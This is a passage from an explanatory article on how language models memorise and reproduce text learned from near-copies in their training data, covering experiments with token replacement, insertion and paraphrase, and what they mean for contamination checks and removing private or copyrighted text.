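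| insert 1 random token after every token | 0.21 |
| paraphrase with GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| paraphrase with Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

A model that learned only short unbroken runs would also benefit from copies with 10 tokens replaced at random, because any given run of six tokens survives intact in about half of them. The replacement results could therefore arise without the model learning patterns with gaps.

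The insertion results are better evidence. The value was 0.83 when a single random token separated the 20-token pieces, but only 0.48 when Shilov and colleagues scattered the pieces separately through the training data. The model had evidently learned links between the pieces across the random tokens. The copies still helped even when a random token followed every original token, so that no two original tokens were adjacent.

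Some of this benefit may come from learning which words occur together, regardless of order. Copies whose ten-token pieces were shuffled also helped more than the same pieces scattered separately. Shilov and colleagues suggest that attention learns to ignore the inserted tokens, but they didn't test this.

Exact wording mattered more than meaning. Paraphrases helped less than copies with 15 random token replacements, which had a value of 0.43. Paraphrases that shared more four-token runs with the original helped more. When the researchers replaced 10 tokens, using words that fitted the context instead of random ones raised the value only from 0.54 to 0.65.

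Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset, for variants of passages with about 1,000 exact copies. They estimate that each passage has another 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French towns that differ only in the name and a few facts. A common cleaning method removes repeated runs of at least 50 tokens, but it would leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each passage.

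### Completing passages removed from training

A model can also complete a passage it never saw verbatim when its training data contains near-copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens and gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. The model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 passages. The researchers then removed all exact copies of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

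Many of these were template texts, such as study-guide citations and pages about the history of a surname. The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of the passages and found near-copies of every one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a replication on the open model OLMo-2-1B, in which many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues then removed all training text that shared a run of five or more tokens with the passages. The share of passages that the retrained model could complete fell to about 1%, and those it could still complete were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also removed 31% of the training data.

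In another experiment, they took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 versions of each by replacing tokens at different random positions. They then fine-tuned existing models on these versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete an original text word for word when every version had about half its tokens replaced.

Versions with a single unbroken run of 25 original tokens, surrounded by random ones, mostly failed. The gapped versions may have worked better because they preserved relationships across the whole text. But they also contained about five times as many original tokens, and many still had short unbroken runs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gaps.

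### Memorising or generalising?

These results create a problem for common definitions of training data, which count a passage as part of a training set if the two share at least one n-gram of a chosen length. Replacing every fifth token leaves 80% of a passage unchanged, but the copy and the original share no run of five tokens. A model may learn the passage from such copies even though a definition that uses n-grams of five or more tokens classes it as absent. A smaller n finds more of these copies but also matches unrelated text that contains the same phrase.

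Some definitions allow for gaps. According to Shilov and colleagues, Llama 2's developers checked for test questions in the training data by looking for matching runs of at least ten tokens, with up to four mismatches. This method finds more near-copies than exact matching does, but it still needs a cut-off.

Whether completing a passage absent from the training data counts as memorising depends on the comparison we use. Álvarez Lucendo describes counterfactual memorisation, which measures how much a model's output for an example changes when that example is removed from the training data. By this standard, a model hasn't memorised a surname page if it can complete the page equally well without having seen it. It may still have memorised the template, which we could test by removing all the similar pages together. Continuing a list of Roman numerals is better described as generalising, because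 the model can apply the rule to lists that have no near-copy in the training data.

The distinction matters when developers try to remove private or copyrighted text from a model. Retraining without the text is the usual standard for success, but Liu and colleagues' retrained model could still reproduce many of the deleted passages. To prevent this, developers would have to remove the near-copies too, or block the text when the model generates it.
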